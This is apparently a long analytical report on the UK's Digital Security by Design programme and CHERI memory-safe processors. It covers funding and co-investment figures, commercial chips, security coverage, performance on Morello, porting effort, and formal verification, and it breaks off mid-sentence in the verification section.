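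The evaluation also has no comparison group. RSM and UKRI agreed that there were too few projects, and too few similar ones outside the programme, to estimate what would have happened without the money. RSM instead looked for evidence that each step towards the programme's goals had taken place and that the programme had contributed to it. Of the 25 people it interviewed for the final evaluation, 21 had received awards. Those 21 knew the work well but had reasons to speak favourably of it, and many hoped for further funding.

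### What counts as co-investment

The £238 million counted as industry's contribution is twice what the government had asked for, but it covers three kinds of spending, which RSM defines using UKRI's rules.

Companies promised about £4.4 million as their share of the cost of funded projects. A further £102 million was "accompanying" investment, which is spending on the funded work beyond the costs that the grant recognised. Arm provided most of the accompanying investment while developing Morello.

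The remaining £132 million or so, about 55% of the total, was "aligned" investment. Companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon spent this money on their own related work, such as Microsoft's work on CHERIoT, and UKRI believes the programme helped bring about that spending. Without aligned investment, the total would be about £107 million, below the £117 million target.

Aligned investment is still useful evidence, because a company that spends its own money without a grant probably sees some value in the technology. But it is hard to know how much of that money Microsoft would have spent anyway, since it had worked with the Cambridge researchers for years. The total also includes an estimated £1.7 million to £2.8 million for staff time at organisations that received Morello boards, which UKRI calculated by multiplying 540 months of work by typical salaries for software developers. However,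 RSM calls the overall figure conservative because some companies did not disclose their spending.

UKRI's summary of the programme, last updated on 22 June 2026, gives different totals from RSM's. It puts the public budget at £70 million, plus £13.5 million added during the programme, and "recognised industry co-investments" at £270 million. RSM's figures, which run to the 2024–25 financial year, are £70 million plus £30 million from other parts of government.

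UKRI does not explain the difference, but it may have treated £16.5 million of the £30 million as spending alongside the programme. That £16.5 million consists of £15 million from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and £1.5 million for a defence competition. The rest is £12.96 million from DSIT and its predecessor department and £0.5 million through an agreement with the Ministry of Defence. Together these make £13.46 million, almost exactly the sum UKRI says was added to the budget.

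UKRI's industry figure can be reconciled with RSM's in a similar way. Adding the whole £30 million from government to RSM's private total gives between £268 million and £270 million. UKRI's "industry" co-investment therefore probably includes public money, although companies may also have reported new spending in the year after the evaluation. If it does include public money, adding UKRI's £83.5 million to its £270 million would count about £13.5 million twice.

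### From phones to microcontrollers

Under the original business case, CHERI would reach the public through Arm. Arm would put it into a reference design, a standard processor design that other companies license and build into their own chips. If a major operating system such as Android or iOS then supported it, CHERI could spread to hundreds of millions of devices, and only a few companies would have to decide to adopt it.

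By 2025, RSM judged this unlikely in the medium term. It considered the technology sound but thought nobody would pay to update so much existing software unless a major supplier of phones or operating systems demanded it. Projects in the programme had typically needed to change less than 0.1% of the code they moved to CHERI. But 0.1% of a 100-million-line collection of software is 100,000 lines, and developers would also have to recompile and test the rest.

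Chip designers also had reasons to wait. DSIT found that phone chips are expensive to design and carefully optimised to save power, and that CHERI would have to compete for space with features that more customers ask for. People interviewed by RSM said that Arm was not actively working to commercialise CHERI and had reportedly postponed it. RSM thought this might have weakened other companies' confidence. Arm said it was still interested and was designing its own compartment technology to be fully compatible with CHERI's approach.

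Morello had given researchers hardware to write software for, but the old deadlock remained in the phone market. Microcontrollers avoid much of this problem because they are simpler and cheaper to design, and a new device may run only a small amount of software, which its maker can write for CHERI from the start. RISC-V is open, so a small company can build on existing designs without waiting for Arm to change its plans. The economic case can also be stronger, because a factory controller may stay in use for many years and its owner would save money if it needed fewer urgent patches. For these reasons, DSIT named embedded systems, the small computers built into other devices, as the sector likely to adopt CHERI first. It expected slower progress in cars, defence and telecoms equipment, where companies replace technology less often.

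The change of direction also narrowed what the programme could achieve in the near term. A CHERI microcontroller can protect the device it controls, or a small security processor inside a larger chip, but it does not protect programs running on the main processor of a server or phone.

### Which CHERI chips are on sale

When RSM finished its evaluation, three companies were preparing CHERI processors for the market and none had one on sale. In October 2023, Codasip had announced the first commercial implementation, in its X730 processor, without money from the programme. Secqai had moved from quantum encryption to CHERI chips after learning of the technology through the programme. SCI Semiconductor was set up to commercialise CHERIoT.

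SCI's plans for its first chip, ICENI, are the best documented. In April 2025, *Project Sunburst* (Ferris and Povey, 2025) forecast the first evaluation chips for the end of that year and high-volume production for the first quarter of 2026. The chip would use a 22-nanometre process and run at up to 300 MHz, much slower than Morello but fast enough for many control tasks. SCI shortened the work by drawing on an open chip design from the Sunburst project. In November 2025, SCI's contributor to the CHERIoT project blog (CHERIoT, 2025) reported that the first chips were on their way back from the factory and that mass production would begin in the new year.

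By March 2026, one of them was running on a development board. CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026) calls it the first CHERIoT processor made in silicon, after several years of simulators and FPGA boards. The post discloses that its author co-founded SCI.

SCI raised £5 million in September 2026 to increase production. By then it had more than £2 million in orders for ICENI (Tech.eu, *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips*, 2026). A factory in Germany makes the chips and SCI packages them in Britain, but demand had exceeded SCI's manufacturing capacity, according to *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M as Its Memory-Safe Chip Goes From Concept to* (Today's Startup News, 2026). In November 2026, *SCI Semiconductor* (Hackett, 2026) still described the company as developing the ICENI range.

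ICENI exists and customers have ordered it, but it is unclear whether an ordinary buyer can yet get one off the shelf. Sonata, a physical board that lets engineers evaluate CHERI, did go on general sale.

### Government support since 2025

In April 2025, as the programme was ending, the government began looking for a contractor to help put CHERI into working products. DSIT's notice, *Adoption of Cheri Technology II* (2025), valued the contract at £800,000 before tax. DSIT argued that the technology was now commercially viable but that private companies still invested too little in memory safety. It warned that the programme's progress could become outdated without further help.

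PA Consulting won the work. Ravishankar (2026), in *CHERI Secure by Design Managed Deployment Programme*, describes how the firm chose where to begin. Its team first compared seven sectors, looking for places where memory-safety bugs posed a serious risk, the service mattered nationally and the equipment was due for replacement soon. Within those sectors it identified 25 high-risk subsystems and shortlisted six uses. It then drew up detailed plans for four projects:

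- a device that isolates the displays of high-security workstations, to prevent hidden transfers of data;
- a module that protects positioning and timing signals used in defence and critical infrastructure;
- controllers that adjust electricity demand in homes and businesses;
- equipment that restores power and controls local electricity networks.

All four were due to begin in April 2026, in a phase planned to last until March 2030. The aim is to bring each product to technology readiness level 8, at which a complete system has passed its tests and is ready for use. PA had spoken to more than 30 organisations and collected 15 letters of support, which do not commit anyone to buying a product.

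Ravishankar reports that projects moved fastest when they had a deadline, such as a planned replacement of equipment or a new regulation. Suppliers also became more willing to invest when several customers expressed interest together. Both observations fit the original diagnosis of the market failure, since a chip maker takes less risk by going first when it can see a group of buyers.

A much larger sum is going to the companies that make the chips and tools. In UKRI's *£21 million backing for technology to stop cyberattackers*, Innovate UK and DSIT commit up to £21 million through two competitions. Three companies share almost £15 million for hardware:

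- EnSilica is developing a microcontroller that connects sensors and other equipment to a network in vehicles and factories.
- SCI Semiconductor is building a faster successor to its first design, which will include a small AI accelerator.
- lowRISC is preparing a 64-bit processor that can run Linux, and plans to use it in future security platforms such as OpenTitan, an open design for a root of trust.

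The lowRISC project is a step back towards larger processors, this time on RISC-V.

The other £6.1 million pays for software. Capabilities Limited, a company formed by members of the Cambridge team, is preparing security features from CheriBSD to be added to the main version of FreeBSD. If FreeBSD's developers accept them, manufacturers will no longer need a separate research version of the operating system. The University of Birmingham is improving support for CHERI in Zephyr, an operating system for small devices, and the University of Manchester is writing a new one, MicrOS. SCI is making tools that find errors in C and C++ programs and help developers use Rust, a newer language that prevents many memory-safety bugs. Sensor IT is building a secure gateway for older industrial equipment.

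The companies also have an industry body, the CHERI Alliance, which formally launched in November 2024. Codasip founded it, and RSM counted 23 member organisations in 2025. Its working groups deal with practical obstacles to adoption and promote common standards, so that a tool written for one company's CHERI processor is more likely to work with another's. DSIT funds the Alliance but has not published the amount. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, is a member.

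### How far the programme succeeded

RSM judged the programme a success "against its initial objectives for activities and outputs", and the case for this is strong. Arm built and delivered a new kind of processor during a pandemic and a worldwide chip shortage. Other participants produced at least 31 pieces of software and tested the technology in several industries. The programme's managers also saw that Microsoft's work offered another way to reach the market, and funded Sunburst late in the programme. Without that funding, companies would have had only Morello to test, with no sign that Arm intended to sell a successor.

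CHERI also became better known among governments. The White House and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency mentioned it in publications on memory safety, and it appears in Britain's cyber and semiconductor strategies. The programme's supporters say CHERI can block around 70% of ongoing vulnerabilities, which would be well above the original goal of half.

Goodacre goes further than RSM and says the programme demonstrably broke the market failure. He also says large technology companies are designing CHERI into most of their root-of-trust devices. If true, this would matter for the security of AI chips, but he names no company or product, and companies rarely publish such plans.

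The programme has fallen short on adoption. After six years of work, no CHERI product was on the market by July 2025, so the programme could not yet have prevented attacks on ordinary users. Whether the technology was "proven" in two major markets depends on how much weight one gives to demonstrations on prototype boards. The software from the funded projects had not become commercial products either, and one participant told RSM that some of it was hard for others to use because its developers lacked the resources to maintain it. Only one of the 20 software projects brought small and large companies together, which RSM called a missed opportunity. CHERI was known mostly to technical staff, and the senior managers who would approve spending on it knew little about it.

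Goodacre's claim about the market failure is also hard to reconcile with DSIT's tender, which justified more public spending by citing continuing private underinvestment. SCI's finances suggest that the market still depends heavily on the state. According to Today's Startup News, the company had £7.7 million in government contracts in September 2026, nearly four times the value of its orders. But private investors did fund SCI, and Microsoft and Codasip developed CHERI processors without grants from the programme, so the deadlock is weaker than in 2018.

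New processors take years to reach customers, so a lack of sales in 2025 does not mean that CHERI will fail. But even if companies spend everything they had forecast, private investment will reach only about £429 million, against a target of £800 million by 2027. RSM thought the target could be met only if a CHERI chip became available for commercial products and many more companies, including small ones, began investing in those products.

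## How much protection CHERI gives and what it costs

Microsoft first used a figure of about 70% to describe how common memory-safety bugs were. Supporters of CHERI often cite it as the share of software vulnerabilities that CHERI can block, which the original figure did not measure.

### Where the figure of 70% comes from

About 70% of the vulnerabilities to which Microsoft assigns a CVE each year are memory-safety bugs, according to Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019). A CVE is an entry in a public catalogue of known security flaws. The figure came from a talk Matt Miller gave earlier that year and covers only Microsoft products. The post argued for memory-safe languages such as Rust and did not mention CHERI.

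The share can be very different in other software, and it can change over time. Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*, examined ten years of reports on seven open-source databases and classed only 92 of 1,448 CVEs, or 6.4%, as memory-safety bugs. This is a rough estimate, because they sorted the reports with a language model and did not check its answers against a hand-labelled sample. But the true share could be near 70% only if the model had missed most of the memory-safety bugs. In Android, the share fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024, after Google introduced measures against such bugs.

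UKRI's *Digital Security by Design (DSbD) programme outcomes* claims that recompiling software for CHERI would deal with "100%" of the memory-safety vulnerabilities reported in the past, but later puts the share at 70% to 100%, depending on the software. If 70% of all vulnerabilities are memory-safety bugs, this range means that CHERI would stop between 49% and 70% of all vulnerabilities. The popular claim of 70% therefore relies on the top of UKRI's range.

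British ministers have made a different claim, about "the most common cyber attacks". The number of vulnerabilities of a given type doesn't show how common attacks using them are, because criminals may exploit one bug thousands of times and never use another. In slides covering Microsoft's CVEs from 2006 to 2019, Miller (2020) notes that most vulnerabilities are not known to have been exploited. Many attacks, such as emails that trick employees into giving away passwords, also need no software bug. Neither Microsoft's figure nor UKRI's measures attacks, so they do not support the ministers' claim.

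### How many past vulnerabilities CHERI would have stopped

Joly, ElSherei and Amar (*Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*, 2020) considered all the memory-safety vulnerabilities reported to Microsoft in 2019. They concluded that CHERI, combined with other defences, would have reliably stopped at least two thirds of them. The assessment was theoretical and predated Morello. They also ran CheriBSD on an emulator to look for weaknesses, and wrote working exploits against it and a web browser engine. They thought CHERI did very well against out-of-bounds accesses but needed more protection against use-after-free bugs and type confusion, in which a program treats one kind of object as another.

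Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022) reports that bounds checking and existing defences would have stopped about 43% of the vulnerabilities submitted to Microsoft in 2019, and that adding temporal safety for the heap would raise this to almost 70%. It doesn't say whether these are shares of all the vulnerabilities or only of the memory-safety bugs. They are probably shares of the memory-safety bugs, since the higher figure is close to the two thirds that Joly and colleagues reported.

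Microsoft has published two separate figures of about 70%: the share of its vulnerabilities that are memory-safety bugs, and the share of those bugs that CHERI could stop with temporal safety. Multiplying them shows that CHERI could stop a little under half of all Microsoft's vulnerabilities. Without temporal safety, it could stop 43% of the memory-safety bugs, or about 30% of all the vulnerabilities.

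A study with no apparent ties to CHERI's designers gives similar results for operating system kernels. In *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 439 vulnerabilities of all kinds, 101 from FreeBSD and the rest from Linux, with at least two people classifying each one. They found that CHERI would block 35% of them without revocation and 61% with revocation, which disables old pointers to freed memory.

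The lower figure applies for now, because CheriBSD offers revocation to applications but not inside its own kernel. Li and colleagues say it is unclear whether revocation can be made practical there. A kernel allocates and frees memory very often, in Linux's case for every network packet, and frequent sweeps would slow it down. The bugs CHERI blocks still include the most serious ones, which let an attacker read or write kernel memory and take over the machine. Those it misses include resource leaks, reads of uninitialised memory and logic errors.

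Faily is also sceptical of the broader claims. By his count, CHERI's default protection deals with only two of the top ten categories in a standard list of software weaknesses. CHERI needs revocation to protect against the top category, use-after-free.

These studies assume that the surrounding software uses CHERI correctly, but the memory allocator may not. Bramley, Jacob and colleagues (2023), in *Picking a CHERI Allocator*, began with a very simple allocator that had not been adapted for CHERI. It compiled and handed out memory, but every capability it returned covered the entire heap, so a program using it would have had almost no protection against overflows from one object into another.

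They then tried five simple attacks on several allocators, assuming that the attacker already controlled part of the program. Only snmalloc withstood all five. CheriBSD's default allocator, jemalloc, failed three.

In one of these attacks, a trusted part of the program fills a 256-byte block with data, shrinks the block to one byte and passes it to the attacker's code. The attacker should now be able to reach only that byte. But if the attacker asks a vulnerable allocator to enlarge the block to 256 bytes again, the allocator returns a capability for the original memory with the old data still in it. If that data includes other capabilities, the attacker gains those too. The allocator can prevent this by overwriting the unused bytes with zeros when it shrinks the block.

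### Slowdowns on Morello

Microsoft observes that security technologies rarely become widely used if they slow programs down by more than 5%, and almost never if they slow them by more than 10%. Researchers usually measure CHERI's effect on performance by compiling a program twice, once as ordinary or hybrid code and once as pure-capability code, and running both versions on the same Morello board. The results vary greatly between programs.

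| Workload | Slowdown | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite, a database built into other programs | None detectable | Meignan--Masson and colleagues |
| LadyBugDB, a graph database | Negligible | Meignan--Masson and colleagues |
| Redis, an in-memory database | 5% | Meignan--Masson and colleagues |
| LevelDB, with data on disk | 48% | Meignan--Masson and colleagues |
| LevelDB, with data in memory | 53% | Meignan--Masson and colleagues |
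| Seven small C programs using jemalloc | 56% | Bramley and colleagues |
| The same programs using snmalloc | 61% | Bramley and colleagues |

Meignan--Masson and colleagues summarise CHERI's performance overhead for databases as 20% to 60%, but only one of the four complete databases they managed to run in pure-capability mode, LevelDB, falls within that range. The other three slowed down by 5% or less. The paper's figures also exclude the overhead of revocation, which Morello Linux does not support.

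Much of the variation comes from how heavily a program relies on pointers. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small memory much faster than main memory. Morello's first-level data cache holds 64 KiB per core, enough for 8,192 ordinary pointers but only 4,096 capabilities. The cache loads data in 64-byte lines, each of which can hold eight ordinary pointers or four capabilities. A program that spends its time following pointers therefore waits for main memory more often when it uses capabilities.

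LevelDB is such a program. It collects new records in a skip list, a structure whose entries contain pointers to later ones, so finding a record means following a chain of pointers. When Meignan--Masson and colleagues tested a skip list by itself, CHERI slowed it by 15% to 56%. SQLite instead keeps its records in 4 KiB blocks and mostly links the blocks with integers, which stay the same size under CHERI.

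CHERI also increased memory use by up to 66% in Redis and LevelDB, but hardly at all in SQLite and LadyBugDB. Redis still ran almost as fast as before because it handled relatively few operations per second, so the extra work on each one made little difference.

Data structures that several processor cores update at once slowed down the most. To avoid conflicts, the cores use atomic instructions, which read and change a value in one uninterruptible step. These instructions are slow for capabilities on Morello. One queue took more than nine times as long under CHERI in the worst case, though the slowdown fell to 149% when more threads were competing for it. Complete databases slowed down less than their individual components because they also spend time on tasks such as interpreting queries and writing logs.

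### How much software choices matter

Bramley and colleagues found that snmalloc was 1.24 times as fast as jemalloc in pure-capability code. On these averages, a program moved to CHERI would run 56% slower if it kept jemalloc, but less than 30% slower if it also switched to snmalloc. Snmalloc was also the safer allocator, resisting all five attacks.

Small assumptions in existing code can have much larger effects. Lowther, Jacob and Singer (2023), in *CHERI Performance Enhancement for a Bytecode Interpreter*, moved MicroPython, a version of Python for small devices, to Morello. At first, their benchmarks took on average five times as long as in ordinary code, and two took at least 100 times as long.

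The main cause was that MicroPython divides its memory into blocks four times the size of an integer, or 32 bytes on Morello. Many small objects each fitted in one block when pointers were 8 bytes long but needed two when pointers grew to 16. The allocator moves the starting point of its search for free memory only when it allocates a single block. It now almost never did that, so it kept searching through the same occupied blocks. Lowther and colleagues based the block size on the size of a pointer instead, which removed the hundredfold slowdowns.

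They found a similar assumption in the rule for storing data about function calls, and then removed some unnecessary instructions from the compiled program by hand. After these changes, benchmarks took an average of 1.7 times as long as in ordinary code, and the worst took about twice as long. A measurement taken soon after a program first runs on CHERI may therefore greatly overstate how much CHERI slows it down.

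A program divided into compartments takes extra time to switch between them. Kressel and colleagues measured a typical switch on Morello at under 400 processor cycles, or 900 to 1,000 when the necessary data was not in the cache. They isolated small functions in libsodium, a cryptography library, with an overhead of 0.1% to 12%. The 12% overhead came from isolating one encryption function that repeatedly called a helper outside its compartment, and it fell when they put the helper in a compartment as well.

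Separating SQLite's file-handling code from the rest of SQLite increased its running time by 120%, because the two parts called each other constantly. Developers can therefore avoid much of this slowdown by placing compartment boundaries where few calls cross them. Even with the slowdown, the separated version ran 1.4 times as fast as SQLite on ordinary Debian Linux, where the processor's older memory protection separates applications from the kernel.

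### Which costs come from the prototype

Arm had limited time and money to adapt its existing Neoverse N1 processor for Morello. The CHERI Alliance's *Recent advances in CHERI enhancing stability, maturity, and accessibility* names two resulting compromises. Arm did not widen the memory buses to match the size of a capability, and it did not extend the branch predictor to predict bounds. A branch predictor guesses which instructions the program will need next so the processor can start on them early. Microsoft, a partner in the Morello project, says the board gives an upper limit on CHERI's overhead for a server-class processor.

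The CHERI Alliance represents companies that want to sell the technology, but Bramley and colleagues reached a similar view from their measurements. One of their benchmarks ran at less than half its normal speed even though it hardly used the allocator. Simple tests showed no penalty for reading through a capability or adding to its address. However, calling a function in another library was much slower in pure-capability code, possibly because the branch predictor had not been extended. The compiler also sometimes used two instructions for capability code when one would have been enough. They concluded that immature compilers and prototype hardware probably contributed at least as much to the slowdown as capabilities themselves, though they could not separate the effects.

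Better compilers and a processor designed for CHERI from the start should therefore reduce the slowdowns, but nobody can tell from Morello's results by how much. Some overhead would remain in any case, because capabilities are twice as large as ordinary pointers. A chip designer could compensate with larger caches, but these would take up more silicon.

### The effort of moving software to CHERI

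UKRI says that developers typically have to change from less than 0.1% to 1–2% of a program's lines. The most favourable evidence comes from ordinary desktop software. Watson, Laurie and Richardson (2021) built a prototype CHERI desktop for *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem*, a study funded by Digital Security by Design. According to Bramley and colleagues, it included the X11 display system and the KDE environment, and only 0.026% of the lines needed adapting. Watson and his co-authors worked for the Cambridge team's company, Capabilities Limited, so they knew CHERI far better than most developers would.

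Code that manages memory directly takes more work to port to CHERI. Bramley and colleagues found that developers had changed 0.4% of the memory allocator jemalloc, about 1% of snmalloc and 6.7% of dlmalloc, which are also allocators. The databases mostly needed few changes. Meignan--Masson and colleagues added 140 lines to Redis's 281,000 and 35 to SQLite's 404,000.

Two other databases, MySQL and DuckDB, did not work properly. MySQL depends on OpenSSL, a cryptography library that had no pure-capability version. DuckDB ran only simple queries, even after the researchers fixed several problems with pointer sizes and pointers stored as integers. Counts of changed lines leave out projects that fail and the time spent finding the right lines to change. Converting the FreeBSD kernel to pure-capability code took seven months, according to Li and colleagues, although many of its device drivers then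 needed only a couple of changed lines.

### The defence trial

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) carried out the longest study of what ordinary developers experience with CHERI. It invited proposals from companies and universities, received 29 and funded 15 teams for up to 12 months. Each team received a Morello board and chose its own software to port to it. The choices included a smart camera, drone control software, a vehicle monitoring system and an operating system kernel. Only one team had extensive experience with CHERI, though six others had taken part in the Technology Access Programme.

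Faily analysed the teams' final reports by labelling passages with themes and grouping them until further reports produced nothing new. He identified six kinds of obstacle:

- **Dependencies:** Software that a team relied on was not available for CHERI. One team could not install a Python package because it needed two common numerical libraries that nobody had moved to CheriBSD.
- **Lack of knowledge:** Instructions were often outdated, scattered across several websites or written for experts. Teams had particular trouble finding out how to use compartments, and did not all agree on what the term meant.
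- **Missing tools:** Some debuggers and code analysers did not work properly with CHERI. One team could debug its compartments only by making the program print messages.
- **Old assumptions in code:** A widely used build tool, CMake, worked out the type of processor from the size of a pointer and so failed to recognise Morello correctly.
- **Performance:** One team measured up to 35% less throughput in a popular framework for communication between programs.
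- **Instability:** Some boards reset themselves or took unpredictable times to start, and faulty drivers crashed CheriBSD.

These problems slowed the work, and many teams had to reduce what they had agreed to deliver. But most teams succeeded at least partly, and the changes to the code were usually small. For one library of 216,650 lines, the team wrote ten lines to set up the build tools and changed another 39. CHERI's compilers and debuggers also found memory errors that other tools had missed. One team thought software was worth testing on Morello even if customers would run it on ordinary processors.

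The trial provides good evidence about the difficulty of adopting CHERI but little about its security. The teams mainly tested whether their programs still worked and only occasionally tried to trigger out-of-bounds accesses. Faily coded the reports alone and could not quote them because of commercial restrictions. Some obstacles may be temporary, especially those caused by an experimental board and an immature operating system. The CHERI Alliance says Arm could not be expected to verify Morello as thoroughly as a commercial chip.

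CHERI stops a program that attempts a forbidden access, which may be dangerous if the program is flying a drone, so developers have to decide how the system will recover. Defence and aviation software also needs certification, but the open-source projects CHERI depends on often lack the necessary records of requirements and testing.

### Memory-safe languages and memory tagging

Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent many of the same bugs without a new processor. Rust's compiler rejects many unsafe programs before they run, whereas CHERI catches errors at runtime and usually has to stop the program. Microsoft points out that a program written in a safe language is therefore more likely to keep running, even where CHERI would make it about as secure. Rust also prevents some bugs that CHERI allows, including many kinds of type confusion.

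Li and colleagues compared Rust and CHERI on Linux driver vulnerabilities from an earlier study of Rust. They estimated that Rust would have prevented 84% of them, CHERI with revocation 70%, and CHERI without revocation 38%.

The case for CHERI rests mainly on the billions of lines of C and C++ already in use. Rewriting them in Rust would be extremely expensive, but much of the code needs only recompiling and small changes to work with CHERI. CHERI's designers and their industry partners therefore argue that it may offer "the fastest path to widely deployed memory safety" (Filardo, Laurie and colleagues, 2024). CHERI can also protect Rust programs. Low-level Rust code sometimes has to switch off the compiler's checks in sections marked "unsafe", where a mistake can expose all of the program's memory. On a CHERI processor, the hardware would still enforce the bounds of each pointer.

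Memory tagging is easier to adopt than either. Arm's version, the Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), gives each 16-byte piece of memory one of 16 tags and puts a matching tag in the pointer. If the tags differ when the program uses the pointer, the processor reports an error. Pointers stay the same size, so most programs need few changes outside the memory allocator.

Processors with MTE are already on sale, and Meignan--Masson and colleagues got all six of their databases working on one. The slowdown averaged 1% for Redis and 7% for LevelDB, and was at most 6% for MySQL. MTE slowed LadyBugDB by 9% to 14%, more than CHERI did, because the processor has to set new tags each time the program allocates or frees memory.

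MTE can miss errors because two pieces of memory may have the same tag by chance. In 200 runs of each test, it caught 89% of out-of-bounds accesses and 88% of use-after-free errors. CHERI caught every out-of-bounds access, including those on the stack, which MTE currently protects only on Android. CHERI could not catch use-after-free errors in these tests because Morello Linux has no revocation. Neither technology detected reads of uninitialised memory.

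A detection rate of almost 90% is very useful for finding accidental bugs, since a company with millions of devices will soon receive a report of each bug. It is less useful against an attacker who can try repeatedly or find out the tags. Microsoft warns that an attacker who learns the tag of an address can create a pointer that MTE will accept, whereas CHERI does not rely on a secret. Microsoft also suggests that a CHERI processor with memory tags could change a block's tag as soon as the program frees it. This would immediately stop old pointers from working, while CHERI would prevent attackers from forging new ones.

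## What has been formally proved about CHERI processors

The published proof about Arm's Morello platform covers only its instruction set architecture and shows that this specification has one central security property. It does not cover the circuits Arm built, the rest of the board or any software. On Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers behind the proof warned against reading it as a general statement that "Morello is secure". RSM's final evaluation for UKRI calls the "design, implementation, and formal verification of the Arm Morello platform" a significant milestone, which could suggest that the whole chip or board was proved correct.

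It still made sense to start with the specification, because every chip that follows a flawed specification has the same flaw, and the manufacturer can rarely fix it once the chips are in use.

### From Arm's manual to a theorem prover

Arm's manual for the instruction set underlying Morello has about 8,200 pages, and the Morello supplement adds 1,200. Arm also describes the behaviour of each instruction in its Architecture Specification Language (ASL), which a computer can execute. *Verified Security for the Morello Capability-enhanced Prototype Arm Architecture* (Bauereiss, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) starts from the ASL text for Morello, which has about 62,000 lines and covers 409 instructions, exceptions, virtual memory and the other features of a full Arm processor. An earlier proof for the MIPS version of CHERI covered only about 6,000 lines.

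They first translated the ASL into Sail, a language for describing instruction sets that the Cambridge team and its colleagues had developed. A Sail description reads much like an ordinary program. For a load instruction, it sets out the checks on the capability, the read from memory and the change to the register. Software can turn the same description into an emulator, tests for real hardware, or definitions for a theorem prover. RISC-V International has adopted a Sail description as the reference model for RISC-V.

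The researchers then translated the Sail version into 210,000 lines for Isabelle/HOL, a theorem prover. People write proofs in Isabelle with help from automatic tools, and a small core program checks that every step follows from fixed rules of logic, so a mistake elsewhere in Isabelle cannot make a false proof pass. But for one lemma, the researchers relied on a separate program whose answer Isabelle did not recheck.

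Nobody has proved that the translations preserve the meaning of Arm's original. The team instead generated an emulator from the Sail version and ran a large collection of Arm's compliance tests on it. After they excluded tests of features that the ASL does not fully describe, the emulator passed 98.1% of the tests that Arm's simulator passed. Bauereiss and colleagues say none of the remaining differences affects the security property.

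### What the Morello theorem guarantees

The property is called reachable capability monotonicity. It extends the rule that a program can narrow a capability but not widen it from single instructions to whole sequences of them. Consider again the compartment that parses messages and has only a 16-byte capability for the family name, from 0x1010 up to 0x1020. Its reachable capabilities are all those it could obtain by its own efforts:

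- capabilities in the registers it may read;
- capabilities in memory that it can load through another reachable capability;
- capabilities it can make from these by narrowing or sealing them, or by unsealing them where it has the authority.

Let *R*(*s*) be the set of reachable capabilities when the machine is in state *s*. If a sequence of instructions takes the machine from *s* to *s*′, then, under the theorem's conditions:

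*R*(*s*′) ⊆ *R*(*s*)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. If the parser could not reach a capability for the byte at 0x1020 at the start, no sequence of instructions will give it one, even if an attacker writes them all. Testing could not establish this, because tests can cover only some of the possible programs.

The theorem has five conditions:

1. No external debugger is active, and two experimental instructions that set tags directly are disabled. Where the specification leaves a result open, the result must not give the program a new capability.
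2. The capabilities present at the start have sensible bounds, which do not run past the end of the address space.
3. No instruction raises an exception.
4. The mapping from the program's addresses to physical memory stays the same.
5. If the program invokes a sealed capability, it could already reach the unsealed version.

The guarantee therefore stops when the program calls the operating system or a compartment with different capabilities, because such a call by design brings in capabilities the program did not have. After the call returns, the theorem can apply again from the new state. The software that controls the memory mapping must also be trustworthy. The condition about debuggers matters for AI agreements because a chip's owner may be able to connect one. An inspector would need separate evidence that the manufacturer had permanently disabled debugger access.

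*Morello-Cerise* (2025) covers what happens after control passes between compartments. For one example of protected code on the full Morello specification, it proves that arbitrary untrusted code cannot break the protection. Other protected programs would need their own proofs.

### How the proof works

Bauereiss and colleagues reduced the theorem to four properties that each instruction must satisfy:

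- Any capability it writes to a register comes from capabilities it already had, except in the permitted transfers to other code.
- Any capability it stores in memory comes from capabilities it already had.
- It uses privileged registers only with the necessary permission, apart from a narrow exception for starting exception handlers.
- A capability with suitable bounds and permissions authorises each access to memory.

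If every instruction has these properties, then by induction no sequence of instructions of any length can add to the reachable set.

The hardest part of the proof concerned the instruction that narrows a capability's bounds. Large objects need aligned bounds, so the processor may have to round the requested bounds outwards to multiples of a power of two. The proof had to show that this rounding never goes past the old bounds, which would give the program extra memory. The processor uses the smallest power of two that can represent the requested range. The old capability also encloses that range, so its power of two must be at least as large, and the old bounds must already be multiples of the new one. For example, if the new bounds are rounded to multiples of 2,048 bytes, both old bounds are already multiples of 2,048, so rounding outwards to the nearest multiple can reach them but not cross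 them.

The main proof took two people about 24 person-months between March 2020 and July 2021. Preparation took another 23 person-months, and testing took 17. A tool generated 37,000 lines of the proof, which let the researchers keep up with the new version of the specification that Arm sent each week.

They could therefore report errors while Arm was still able to correct them. Three errors in the specification would have broken the security property:

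- The instruction that narrows bounds could change the leading digits of a bound, even when the program had asked for a range inside the old one.
- A branch instruction could alter a sealed capability, and the altered version would then become available to the exception handler.
- An instruction that fills a block of memory with zeros lacked a capability check, so a program could erase memory it had no right to touch.

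Arm fixed all three before sending the chip's design to the factory. Tests generated from the Sail description found further errors, a couple of which were also in one implementation of Morello.

### Checking a processor's circuits

Engineers describe a processor's circuits at the register transfer level (RTL), in a language such as SystemVerilog. An RTL description defines how the values held in the circuit change at each tick of the clock. It is much harder to get right than the instruction set, because a processor works on several instructions at once and each may take a different amount of time. A circuit can therefore break a security property that its specification guarantees.

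*End-to-End Formal Verification of a RISC-V Processor Extended with Capability Pointers* (Gao and Melham, 2021) describes the first extensive verification of a CHERI processor, the 64-bit CHERI-Flute. Gao and Melham had to translate the Sail specification into SystemVerilog by hand. They verified only instructions that succeed, because an instruction could fail in more than a dozen ways and describing the correct result of each failure would have taken too long.

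In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) removed this obstacle with software that automatically translates Sail into SystemVerilog. Digital Security by Design funded part of the research. CHERIoT-Ibex, the 32-bit core used on the Sonata board, is much simpler than Morello's core. It handles instructions in three stages and has no branch predictor or virtual memory.

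The translated specification acts as a function, Spec. Given the state *a*ₙ before an instruction and the inputs *i*ₙ, which include the instruction itself and any data from memory, it gives the state afterwards:

*a*ₙ₊₁ = Spec(*a*ₙ, *i*ₙ)

A commercial program called a model checker then compared the circuit with this function in four ways:

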